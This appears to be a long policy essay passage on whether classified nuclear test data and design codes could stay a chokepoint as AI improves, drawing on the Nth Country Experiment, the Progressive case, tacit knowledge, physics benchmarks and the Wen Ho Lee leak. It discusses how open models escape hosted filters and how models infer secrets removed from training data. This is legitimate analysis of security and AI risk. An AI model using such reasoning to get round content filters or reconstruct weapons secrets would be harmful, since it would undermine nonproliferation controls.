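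The best counterargument comes from the same article. Allison and Herzog think that language models may soon replace some of the scarce experts a weapons programme needs, and could help produce the material as well as design the weapon. If material became much easier to make, design knowledge would account for more of the remaining difficulty, and withholding it would matter more. But they are describing a possible future. Their numerical index starts detection at 50 and concealment at 20, values they chose to reflect the current consensus that detection is ahead and do not present as measurements. The models they have in mind would also learn from open scientific literature, simulation data and technical manuals, which is a reason to worry about capable general models but weakens the case that danger depends on the archive.

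But Restricted Data also includes enrichment secrets, which would help a newcomer with the harder problem. If any classified nuclear data is a chokepoint for a state without weapons, it is more likely to be these secrets than warhead designs or test records.

### Nuclear states have more to gain from the archive

A state that already has fissile material, working warheads and trained designers faces a different obstacle if it wants a new design but is unwilling to test it. Its simulations can predict how the design will behave, but the only measurements of complete nuclear explosions come from past tests.

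Britain and France rely heavily on simulation for their nuclear weapons programmes. Britain will develop its new warhead using simulation, modelling, supercomputers and lasers instead of explosive tests, according to Breaking Defense's *United Kingdom reveals sovereign nuclear warhead name Astraea* (2024). France stopped testing for good in 1996, according to *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016) by the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, whose military division is responsible for the country's warheads. GAENA's *Simulation et dissuasion nucléaire* (2024), a briefing by CEA retirees, says that the simulation programme guarantees France's current warheads and is preparing future ones.

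Both countries also run new experiments on parts of the problem. At EPURE, their joint facility in France, scientists use X-rays to measure how materials behave under extreme temperature and pressure. A French laser focuses 176 beams on a millimetre-sized target to reproduce conditions found inside a working nuclear weapon (CEA, 2026). These experiments reduce the need for old test data, but none of them is a complete nuclear explosion.

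The fusion work at Livermore gives the best public indication of how much real measurements improve an AI model. Humbird and colleagues greatly reduced their prediction errors by training on past experiments as well as simulations. A weapons laboratory that trained only on simulations would presumably miss a comparable improvement.

NNSA's plans also support this argument. Williams, its administrator, writes that Genesis will draw on the government's "unique classified datasets" and that one of its purposes is to improve warhead designs. He wants the laboratories to devise weapons beyond those already planned, soon enough to influence what adversaries decide. He denies that the United States is in an arms race with Russia or China but says it is in a "capabilities race". His account is good evidence of what NNSA hopes to get from the archive but much weaker evidence that the archive will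 provide it, since he is promoting the programme and does not compare designs made with the old records to designs made without them.

A nuclear state's gain from another's archive would also be limited. Russia inherited the records of more than 700 Soviet tests. China has carried out about 45 by the usual counts, far fewer than the Soviet Union or the United States, so it has more to learn from foreign data. But in the Livermore study the improvement levelled off after 15 to 20 experiments. If the same were true of weapons data, China's own record might be enough for designs close to those it has tested, and the American record would help mainly with unfamiliar designs. North Korea, with six tests, would probably gain more than Russia or China if it had the simulation codes and specialists to use the data.

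Data does not replace material in China's case either. *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* (Zhang, 2026) estimates from satellite images and Chinese publications that China's enrichment capacity will reach about 15.4 million separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year by the end of 2026, roughly double the 2020 level. Zhang concludes that the expansion probably serves China's weapons programme as well as its power stations. A better AI model might improve each warhead or let designers use material more efficiently, but it could not supply the uranium for hundreds more warheads.

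A state that already has nuclear weapons and wants new ones it cannot test therefore depends most on the archive. Terrorists, who come up most often in discussions of AI and nuclear weapons, depend on it least. Using the archive as a chokepoint would do more to slow competition between nuclear powers than to prevent nuclear terrorism.

### Nuclear data is not the only data of this kind

Two other kinds of dangerous data, on viruses and on hacking, clearly do worse on these tests. A well-equipped laboratory can measure a virus again, so restricting one set of results is more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it. Much of the useful hacking data is already public, in catalogues of software flaws and published attack code.

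Secrecy about pathogens can also hinder urgent research, a problem that nuclear secrecy mostly avoids. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the five-level scheme would have worked early in the pandemic, when researchers everywhere needed data on the new virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. This is sensible, but it would remove the controls just as laboratories were producing data fastest. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, adds that nobody has settled how broad the controls must be, or whether they can be limited to human pathogens. Nuclear test records have few civilian users, so there is less pressure to release them, and governments settled the main boundary between secret and public nuclear data decades ago.

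Secret archives held by other parts of government are much stronger candidates for a lasting data chokepoint. Navies have recorded the sounds of foreign submarines since the Cold War, using equipment on the seabed and on ships. Each recording captures one vessel in one place on one day. Nobody can make it again once the submarine has been scrapped, and even a company with a large budget could not have made it in the first place. A model trained on such recordings might find submarines that would otherwise stay hidden. That would be dangerous, because several countries rely on hidden submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

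Old spy-satellite images also can't be recreated, because no new satellite can photograph a missile base as it looked in 1985. Developments Today's *Opening the Vaults* argues that a model trained on open satellite imagery will "never match" one trained on classified imagery. "Never" is too strong, given how fast commercial satellites have improved.

The strong claim should therefore cover only records that states made of events outsiders could not observe and cannot repeat. These include test results and some of the laboratories' other records. Lee describes the laboratories' classified archives as holding results that researchers may be unable to reconstruct or run again. Simulation outputs fit the claim less well, because anyone with the code and a large enough computer can produce more of them.

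Nuclear test data stays useful longer than other data in this class. Submarine recordings lose much of their value when navies replace their fleets, but a 1962 measurement of a nuclear explosion remains valid, even if the instruments were poor. However, test data is scarce partly because governments choose not to test. Navies continue to make new recordings, and a state that resumed testing would immediately start adding to its own archive.

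### What other nuclear states are doing

The United States is one of nine nuclear-armed states, and the others presumably keep design records too. All except Israel are known to have tested nuclear weapons. Britain, France, Russia and China have the longest experience after the United States, but far less is publicly known about how they use AI.

**Britain** already has part of the American archive. *British nuclear weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the United States shares warhead designs and nuclear test data only with Britain, under their Mutual Defence Agreement. The two countries also held joint tests in Nevada, which gave both governments a stake in the results. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs its warheads, has a new supercomputer, Valiant, to check the performance and reliability of the next warhead, according to The War Zone's *How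 The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead*. There is little public evidence of AI work at AWE. Heriot-Watt University's *An awesome partnership* mentions that AWE is exploring joint work with the university's robotics centre on AI, automation and robotics, but does not connect this with weapons data.

France has a supercomputer and an AI supplier that could support a programme like the American one. Between 2021 and 2024, its weapons directorate replaced its supercomputer with EXA1, which CEA rates at more than a hundred petaflops, or a hundred million billion calculations a second. The armed forces ministry also has an agreement with Mistral AI, the leading French developer of language models. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* reports that the models will run on France's own infrastructure and that Mistral will fine-tune them on defence data. A business blog post, gend.co's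 *Mistral AI wins French defence AI framework agreement*, lists the CEA among the bodies that can use the deal. If so, French weapon designers could order fine-tuning without negotiating a new contract. Neither article mentions nuclear weapons data, so this evidence shows only that France could start such a programme fairly easily.

Public evidence about Russia and China is thinner still, but that tells us little because neither publishes anything like NNSA's AI strategy. Zhang notes that China does not officially release even its enrichment capacity. Foreigners can partly estimate that capacity from space, but they cannot observe a training run on a classified computer that way. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads and is producing more for future delivery systems. This gives China a clear reason to be interested,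 as does its fairly short test record, which would make a tool for getting more out of few tests attractive. It also has strong AI companies. Russia has a much larger test record to train on. Whether either country has started such training is unknown.

### One careless or willing holder is enough

A secret is much harder to keep when several holders have it, even if each is careful. Suppose each has a probability *p* of losing something important in any year, and the losses are independent. The chance that none of *n* holders loses anything in *t* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ. If *p* were 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a single holder would have about a 60% chance of keeping its archive safe for fifty years, while five holders would have only about an 8% chance of all doing so.

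Perfect security at the American laboratories would raise that 8% only to about 13%, because the other four archives would be as likely to leak as before. The calculation exaggerates the problem, because the archives differ in content and a leak might expose only a single drawing. A leak from France would reveal what France knows, not the results of a thousand American tests. But a buyer who wants a working design does not need the best one, so for many purposes one archive can substitute for another.

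This has happened with designs on paper. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained centrifuge designs while working for a contractor to a European enrichment company in the 1970s. He used them in Pakistan's programme, and his network later sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. When Libya gave up its programme, it handed over warhead drawings from the network. Investigators traced the drawings to China, so they had spread without a break-in at Los Alamos. Allison and Herzog list the network's exposure among the crises that pushed inspectors to look beyond declared sites and track trade and shipping.

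Insiders can be careless about security for ordinary reasons. In 2018 Russian authorities detained engineers at Sarov, one of the country's two main warhead design centres, for trying to mine bitcoin on a supercomputer that was supposed to stay off the internet. The security department noticed, and there is no sign that weapons data got out.

A state that holds classified data can also collapse. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for programmes that gave former Soviet weapon scientists other work, to make them less tempted to sell their skills. The National Academies name an economic collapse in Pakistan and the fall of the Kim regime in North Korea as possible future cases, and warn that such events can be sudden. They also find that war, corruption or a financial crisis could give a state reasons to help terrorists deliberately.

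AI could increase the danger from anyone who holds classified weapons data and is willing to share it. Khan's customers received drawings and equipment but still needed engineers who could use them. A model trained on an archive might answer those engineers' questions for years, and it would fit on a portable drive. A government that did not want to give away its files could keep the model and sell only the answers.

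This has not happened more often because a nuclear state usually loses influence when another country gets the bomb, and because eighty years of secrecy, treaties and inspections have kept the number of such states to nine. Having so few holders is also an advantage over biology, where Bloomfield and colleagues think their scheme can work in the long run only if all countries with significant biology laboratories adopt similar rules. That means persuading many more governments.

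The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) from helping other countries make nuclear weapons. Providing a trained model would plausibly count as help. But the treaty does not forbid the five from sharing design knowledge with one another, which is why the United States can lawfully share its own with Britain. Russia could give China test data, or a model trained on it, on the same basis. A test archive is also worth most to an established nuclear state that has conducted few tests of its own.

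## Whether the knowledge can be rebuilt without the archive

A few good physicists with a library can work out how to design a crude nuclear weapon, as Livermore showed in the 1960s. The second premise of the chokepoint argument, that outsiders cannot rebuild what is in the archive, therefore fails for the simplest weapons. It holds up much better for modern warheads, whose designers depend on measurements of real nuclear explosions, which nobody can get by reading or reasoning, and on skills that earlier designers never fully wrote down. Strong AI makes the calculations far easier but doesn't supply the measurements.

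### A crude device and a certified warhead

A first nuclear device only has to explode, so it can be heavy and inefficient, and its makers may have only a rough idea of its yield. A modern warhead has to fit on a missile, survive the flight and still work after decades in storage. The American laboratories also have to certify that it will perform as required, without exploding one.

People discussing nuclear secrecy often treat evidence about building a crude device as if it also applied to certifying a missile warhead. Phillips's 1976 student design, for example, showed at most that someone could get a fair way towards a crude device using public sources. It didn't show whether the same sources would be enough to certify a missile warhead.

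### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts worried about the "Nth country", their name for any state that might build one next. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore wanted to find out how far such a country could get. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the lab asked what a few capable physicists could do if they were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons and had access only to unclassified technology.

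The best account of the experiment comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records. In spring 1964, the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished physics doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory the next year. They could read anything in the open literature and use unclassified computing, but had to avoid classified information. All three received Q clearances anyway, because any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it down.

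The committee supervising the Nth Country Experiment communicated with its physicists only in writing, because a raised eyebrow from an experienced designer could have shown them they were on the right track. The laboratory regarded such reactions as a well-known kind of leak. NNSA faces a similar risk when it corrects the labels on Anthropic's test prompts.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The team finished its design in December 1966, after about three person-years, and it underwent a "hypothetical test" the following April. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the summary report, told Dobson that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted on an aeroplane or a truck. Fulton told State Department colleagues in *Briefing on Nth Country Study* that the three had worked only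 part-time and that the result had serious implications for arms control.

According to the declassified summary, the team considered its design credible without a test, but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, are much more powerful and more complicated than the bombs of 1945. Department of Energy reviewers removed the other main conclusions and the entire reading list, so outsiders can't check which books and papers mattered.

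The experiment is strong evidence that the archive was unnecessary for a crude design even in 1967, but it has limits. Nobody built the device, and the team didn't have to make plutonium, which an appendix identified as the main expense. Frank doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American PhDs in the field. The team also reported possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature, so some secret information may have reached them. They relied on experts with classified knowledge to tell them that their design would work. A real Nth country would have had to test the device or remain uncertain.

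### The Progressive case

In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland that explained how the hydrogen bomb works. It is the government's best-known attempt to block publication of a secret assembled from open sources. Morland said that all the information was unclassified. But in addition to using libraries, he had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, who could have given away more than they intended.

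The government argued that the danger came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time, according to the text of the court's opinion published by Issues in Internet Law. With this argument, it did not need to show that any single fact in the article was secret. The argument matters for AI because language models are good at combining scattered public facts.

Judge Robert Warren stopped publication in March 1979. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* quotes his reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, while one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". When the magazine asked him to lift the order, he wrote a classified reply that the defendants were not allowed to read.

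The order lasted about half a year. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator that the supposed secret was already in print. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers then published it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government dropped its case, an appeals court cancelled the order, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

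The government made the secret harder to keep by defending it. When it sued, it revealed to everyone interested that Morland was close to the truth, and when it classified the Argonne letter, it showed them where to look. A government that wants to protect an idea outsiders can work out may do better to say nothing, but then it can't use the courts.

The case is consistent with the Nth Country team's conclusion about testing. One expert wrote, in an affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, that Morland's lines described the idea behind the first hydrogen bombs "very qualitatively". Someone could understand that idea and still be far from having a design that anyone could trust without a test.

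### Why test measurements are hard to replace

Every simulation code contains some numbers that theory does not fix precisely. Researchers adjust these numbers until the code's results match measurements. Without measurements, the code will still produce an answer, but researchers will have nothing to check it against.

The rubber seals from earlier show why a few measurements may not be enough. Suppose that heat and moisture both stiffen a seal, and that over ten years in an ordinary warehouse heat adds *a* per cent and moisture adds *b* per cent. Inspectors find that the seals there have stiffened by 10%, so:

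*a* + *b* = 10

A code with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2 fits this result perfectly, and so does one with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8. Suppose someone moves the seals to a warehouse where moisture has twice the effect. The stiffening will be *a* + 2*b*, which is 12% according to the first code and 18% according to the second. More computing power doesn't help choose between them. The researchers need either a measurement from a damp warehouse or a theory good enough to calculate *b* separately.

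A weapon code presumably has many more uncertain numbers, and only full-scale tests measured all the processes happening together. Dennis (2013), who had no access to classified material, reports in the CIA journal article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that 10% to 30% of American tests served to check the codes' reliability rather than a particular weapon. That would be roughly 100 to 300 of the 1,054 tests in the official count. The checks were fairly loose, since designers were often happy when a result came within 25% of the prediction.

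The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so its designers now have to decide how far to trust their codes for weapons that differ slightly from the ones that were tested. Russia replaces ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, while American weapons change as the laboratories refurbish them. The more a weapon changes, the more its designers rely on their codes and on old measurements that show where the codes are wrong. Livermore's designers said in the article that they were confident because experiments and simulations gave consistent results and because the designers largely agreed with one another. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than a measurement, especially if they all learned from the same codes.

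Outsiders can get around the problem by closely copying an old design, though they would have to obtain it first. They can also accept more doubt than the United States does, since a weapon that only probably works may still deter an enemy. A country can also run its own tests, which would give it real data but expose its programme.

Better physics could reduce the need for old measurements too. In principle, scientists can calculate from quantum mechanics how a material behaves under extreme pressure, even if the calculation is too long for today's computers. If AI finds a shortcut, designers will be able to derive some of the numbers they now tune. The test records would still help check the results, but an outsider without them would be at less of a disadvantage. How far this can go is unclear, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the codes' error comes from physics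 that scientists could calculate this way.

### Skill that is not in the documents

Even a complete set of records would leave out some of what weapons designers know. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that much of this knowledge is tacit, held in people's skill and judgement, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, instead of in words, equations or diagrams. If a generation of designers retired without training successors, the paper argues, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and later scientists' work would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) uses the erosion of tacit knowledge in its account of how disarmament could be made to last.

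The evidence is mostly historical. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos in the Second World War because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original.

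Dennis adds an American case. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device. He also reports that training an excellent astrophysicist to be a good weapons designer takes about ten years, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

In each of these cases, something else could also explain the delay. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by the war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Livermore's designers were deliberately trying novel designs, so their failures are weak evidence of how well they could have copied a Los Alamos weapon. According to press reports that Dennis treats with caution, Pakistan received Chinese bomb blueprints and enriched uranium in 1982. He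 thinks these hardly sped up the programme, since Pakistan still had to learn how to build the weapon. This is perhaps the best case for the argument, because material was less of an obstacle, but it rests on second-hand accounts.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge, which he calls a "show slower", makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but does not stop it.

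If MacKenzie and Spinardi are largely right, a thief who copies the archive will gain less than people fear. The documents will not show a newcomer which small design changes are harmless and which are ruinous if the designers never managed to explain how they could tell. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, summarized this difficulty as "we can know more than we can tell." It also limits what NNSA can expect from its proposed knowledge assistant, because a language model learns only from what people wrote.

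One good reply to this pessimism is that tacit knowledge includes things that people could write down but haven't. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, which covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A laboratory can interview designers before they retire, film a difficult procedure or have staff explain their decisions as they make them. The archive already contains notebooks and films with far more of this kind of detail than the sketch Fuchs handed over.

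Another reply is that equipment comes to replace skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Someone starting a weapons programme today can likewise buy ordinary industrial equipment that does what craftsmen did by hand in 1945. This argument has limits, because Iraq's engineers bought good equipment before 1991 and still needed time to learn how to use it.

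Unlike a document, a model can also answer follow-up questions. A user can describe a failed experiment, send a photograph and ask what went wrong, which is closer to having a teacher than a manual. The model can help only as far as its training or reasoning allows, and users may trust a confident answer that an experienced designer would doubt.

The Nth Country Experiment is a more direct challenge, since its physicists had never designed a weapon. But they only produced a design on paper, and building and assembling a weapon takes other skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument is strongest for modern warheads, where small changes matter and few people have the experience to judge them.

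NNSA could measure how much judgement a model picks up from the archive. It could give the model a list of design changes made before a series of nuclear tests, ask which ones would affect the result, and compare the answers with the records of those tests and with the guesses of experienced designers. The test records would have to stay out of the training data. If the model did no better than a new graduate, that would suggest the documents don't capture the designers' judgement.

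### What strong AI can work out

The three physicists at Livermore spent much of their time finding public research, understanding it and calculating. AI has become very good at this kind of work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can also run programs and search the web, on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields such as fluid flow, materials and gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer.

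OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. The whole set cost $116, about $2.30 per problem. The specialists initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but on rechecking found the errors in their own solutions. Without web access, the model still solved 46, including problems that depend on formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

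A modern Nth country could therefore do the calculations without three of the best young physicists in America, but it would still need people who could tell the model what to calculate. In *TheoPhysEval*, experts chose the problems, stated them precisely and made sure each had an answer. Most were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known methods. They also note that current agents are poor at switching to a more promising question when the first proves too hard. A weapons programme would face many such choices, with no specialist to confirm the final answer.

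The problem that no agent solved asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, so the agents had to work backwards from a result to its cause. Someone trying to reconstruct a secret design from the few facts that governments have released would also have to work backwards, and several causes may fit the same facts, as with the two codes for the rubber seals. But one failure is weak evidence about such problems in general, especially because this problem involved some play on the wording of the question.

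Agents built on open models, whose weights anyone can download, did much worse. With web access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. This gap matters because companies can monitor and filter conversations with the models they host, but a group can avoid those filters by running an open model on its own computers. But open models keep improving, so the gap probably gives governments little more than time to prepare.

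A model may be able to infer secrets that were kept out of its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on pairs of numbers linked by a simple rule such as 3*x* + 2. The rule never appeared in the training data, but the model could state it and compute its inverse. Similarly, a developer could remove every sentence that states a secret and still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. This weakens Khlaaf's objection that a nuclear filter is pointless for a model that never saw classified data. But a model can infer a rule this way only if it has examples, and the useful measurements from nuclear tests are mostly classified.

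The table applies this distinction to the rubber seals.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What AI changes for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Heat stiffens rubber | Little, because it is already in textbooks |
| Calculation from known values | How much a seal of a certain shape stiffens in thirty years | A great deal, because the work becomes fast and cheap |
| Measured properties | How quickly one particular rubber ages | Something, if theory can predict the value accurately enough |
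| Records of past events | How the seals made in 1971 had aged by 1990 | Almost nothing, because only the people who checked them know |
| Practical skill | Recognising a bad seal by touch | Some help with learning, but no substitute for practice |

The archive contains all five kinds of knowledge, so whether AI can recover the secrets is a separate question for each kind. AI most threatens the secrecy of the calculations. Those that are secret only because few people could do them probably won't stay secret for long. Test records report what happened on particular days, which no amount of intelligence can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

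*TheoPhysEval* contains no weapons problems, and there is no public test of whether a model can work out Restricted Data. NNSA may have run one in secret. The cleanest test would repeat the Nth Country Experiment inside an enclave, with a few recent graduates, a leading model and only open literature. In the 1960s, the laboratory treated two facts about the original as unclassified: the team had used only open sources, and it had succeeded. NNSA could publish the same facts about a new experiment, and perhaps how long it took, without releasing any of the design.

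### When a public model's answer matches a secret

If a public model trained only on open text writes a paragraph that matches a classified report, the paragraph may be Restricted Data under the "all data" definition, even though nobody leaked anything. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also read the category as extending beyond the government's own data and research. On the CITP Blog, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson see a high chance of liability even when a model has only combined public sources. A model can't be a defendant, so the government would have to act against the developer or the user.

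As Zhang and Henderson explain, the Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate or receive Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or with "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to do so. A student who gets a secret by accident while doing homework would probably not meet that standard, but the model's developer might. In the *Progressive* case, once the government had shown that the article could cause harm, Judge Warren more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it would. If another judge followed him, a company that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would find it hard to plead ignorance, which would penalise the companies that are most open about the danger.

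The government could also ask a court to block a release in advance, without prosecuting anyone, but the law on this is very uncertain. Warren's order does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court never considered the question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court might have done so if the government had not dropped the case as moot. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. American courts seldom allow such bans.

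Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open model could itself be "born secret" if it holds nuclear information that the public can retrieve. If a company hosts the model and can reliably block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. This approach fits a model that has memorised a secret passage fairly well, but it is less suited to one that can derive the secret from ordinary physics, because that model's weights contain the ability to reason rather than any particular secret.

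The government classified the Nth Country physicists' design but not their ability to produce another one, and Dobson went on to teach physics at a college. A capable model is more like Dobson than like his report. But people can copy a model and ask it the same question a million times, so courts may not want to treat it as they would a physicist.

Enforcement would face the same problem that defeated the government in 1979. If the Department of Energy demands the removal of an alarming answer, anyone who hears of the demand will learn that the answer is probably correct. Testing for such answers is also legally risky, because a company that pushed its own model to design a weapon might create Restricted Data on computers not authorised to hold it. This is another reason to let NNSA do the testing in a classified environment.

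Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. The rules would reveal the least classified information if they covered every detailed answer about weapon design, right or wrong. But rules that broad, like NNSA's broader indicators, would also cover some legitimate physics.

They also wonder whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest putting more effort into blocking later steps toward a weapon. For a crude weapon, that was already good advice in 1967, because fissile material is the main barrier. It is less useful against a nuclear state that wants a better warhead.

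## Keeping the stored data inside

The chokepoint argument also requires that states can confine the data they hold. The American record is mixed. No one is publicly known to have broken into a classified weapons network from the internet and taken data out. But people with clearances have carried secrets out of Los Alamos, and government reviewers have released others by accident. Training AI on the archive makes both problems harder, because staff have to scan old paper records, gather them in one place and let more people and programs work with them.

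### Spies at wartime Los Alamos

During the Second World War, the Army protected Los Alamos with fences, passes and mail censors. At least four people who worked inside the laboratory still gave secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. Fuchs helped design the plutonium bomb, so his work required him to know most of what he passed on.

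Need-to-know still limited the damage. Greenglass saw parts in a workshop, so his sketches were much cruder than the description Fuchs supplied. But detection was slow. Fuchs handed over his description in June 1945 and confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had found traces of him in old Soviet cables and the Soviet Union had tested its copy of the bomb.

### How Wen Ho Lee copied the design codes

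Fuchs could pass on only what he remembered or wrote down. Fifty years later, Wen Ho Lee, an engineer in the Los Alamos division that designs thermonuclear weapons, copied much of the laboratory's design software onto portable tapes. The government's fullest account of the case is *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), testimony to Congress by the Attorney General and the FBI director.

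In 1993 the laboratory's computers had a secure side and an open side, but one storage system served both. Staff often moved unclassified files to the secure side to use its faster machines and then moved the results back. The system relied on the user to label each file. Lee labelled classified files as unclassified and sent them to the open side, where anyone with his user number and password could have reached them from the internet. His own computer had no tape drive, so he copied the files to tape on a colleague's computer in a less secure division. Reno and Freeh said the downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days.

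Lee made one more tape in 1997. Los Alamos had begun to let staff attach tape drives directly to the secure system, so he no longer needed to move the files to the open side first.

The tapes held simulation codes, input files with the exact dimensions of American weapons, and data from nuclear tests. A speaker at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing said the data covered more than 1,000 tests, which would be nearly all of those on the official list. Someone building a surrogate model today would want all three kinds of files, to run a code on the designs and correct it with the test measurements. Some of the codes also came in a version for ordinary computers, so a thief would not have needed a supercomputer to run them.

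The FBI measured the classified data at 806 megabytes, according to the trade report *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000). At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 200 million tokens, slightly more than Sandia's first set of text for the joint training project. That much data would now fit on the cheapest memory stick and take seconds to copy.

### What the government proved

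The FBI was investigating Lee over a separate suspicion that China had obtained information about the W-88, a modern American warhead. A Department of Energy inquiry had named Lee as a likely source, but the FBI never confirmed this. In March 1999, agents searching his office found a printed list of files, and a weapons physicist recognised the files as highly classified material that should not have been on the open system.

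Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts in December 1999. He spent 278 days in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement, and then pleaded guilty to one count. According to the court's *Transcript of Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000), he admitted using an unsecure computer in 1994 to download a national defence file onto a tape, and keeping the tape knowing that he was not allowed to. The government dropped the other 58 counts, including 39 that carried a possible life sentence.

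Judge James Parker told Lee there had never been much dispute that he took the information and put it on tapes, "only about why you did it." The government alleged that he meant to harm the United States. Reno and Freeh insisted that they could have proved every count, but acknowledged that the FBI had found no direct evidence that Lee gave secrets to a foreign government. They inferred his intent from the effort he had made, the fact that his work gave him no reason to collect so much, his search for jobs overseas, and his deletion of the files once he was under investigation. Lee swore that he had never let anyone else have the tapes.

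The evidence supports deliberate, serious mishandling of secrets, but not espionage. The judge said the executive branch had led him astray, and he apologised to Lee for ordering his detention. Seven tapes were missing when the government charged Lee. He said he had destroyed them, and during the plea talks he revealed that he had also made copies. No public record shows that the government recovered any of the tapes or copies.

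Experts also disagreed about how much damage the tapes could have done. Stephen Younger, a senior Los Alamos weapons scientist, testified that they could "change the global strategic balance" if they fell into the wrong hands and were used by someone who knew how. Experts for the defence argued that much of the material was already public, but conceded that they had not examined the tapes. The user's skill matters because much of a designer's judgement is never written down. A general-purpose AI model could now help an unskilled user run old software and understand its files, which makes a similar theft somewhat more dangerous today.

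### Which controls failed

The laboratory's computers had logged almost everything, and investigators later used the logs to reconstruct each transfer, including the contents of the files. But nobody looked at the logs for this purpose until 1999, and by then the files had been on the open system for more than five years.

The Attorney General's Review Team, which examined the FBI's investigation for the Justice Department, concluded in 2000 that agents could have searched Lee's computer files at any time from 1996 to 1998, and perhaps as early as 1994. A search in 1996 would probably have kept Lee from making the 1997 tape.

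Lee also kept his access while he was the main suspect in an espionage case. He could enter a vault of 50,000 classified documents and use the division's classified computers. The FBI at first wanted his access left unchanged so that he would not be alerted. In August 1997 its director told the Department of Energy not to keep Lee's access open for the investigation, but the department did nothing for more than a year. The Review Team thought both agencies had focused too much on Lee's current work and too little on everything he could reach. A laboratory could easily repeat this mistake with an AI system that is allowed to read far more files than its usual tasks require.

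Even cutting off Lee's access did not fully work. After officials barred him from the division in December 1998, he asked the computer help desk to restore his account. The help desk did so because it had not heard about the ban, and he began deleting files. When he found that the system kept backups, the help desk explained how to delete those too.

Prosecution also proved to be a weak control, because the sensitivity of stolen data can make the theft harder to prosecute. To convict Lee at trial, the government would probably have had to reveal weapons secrets in open court, which was one reason it accepted the plea.

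### What changed after the case

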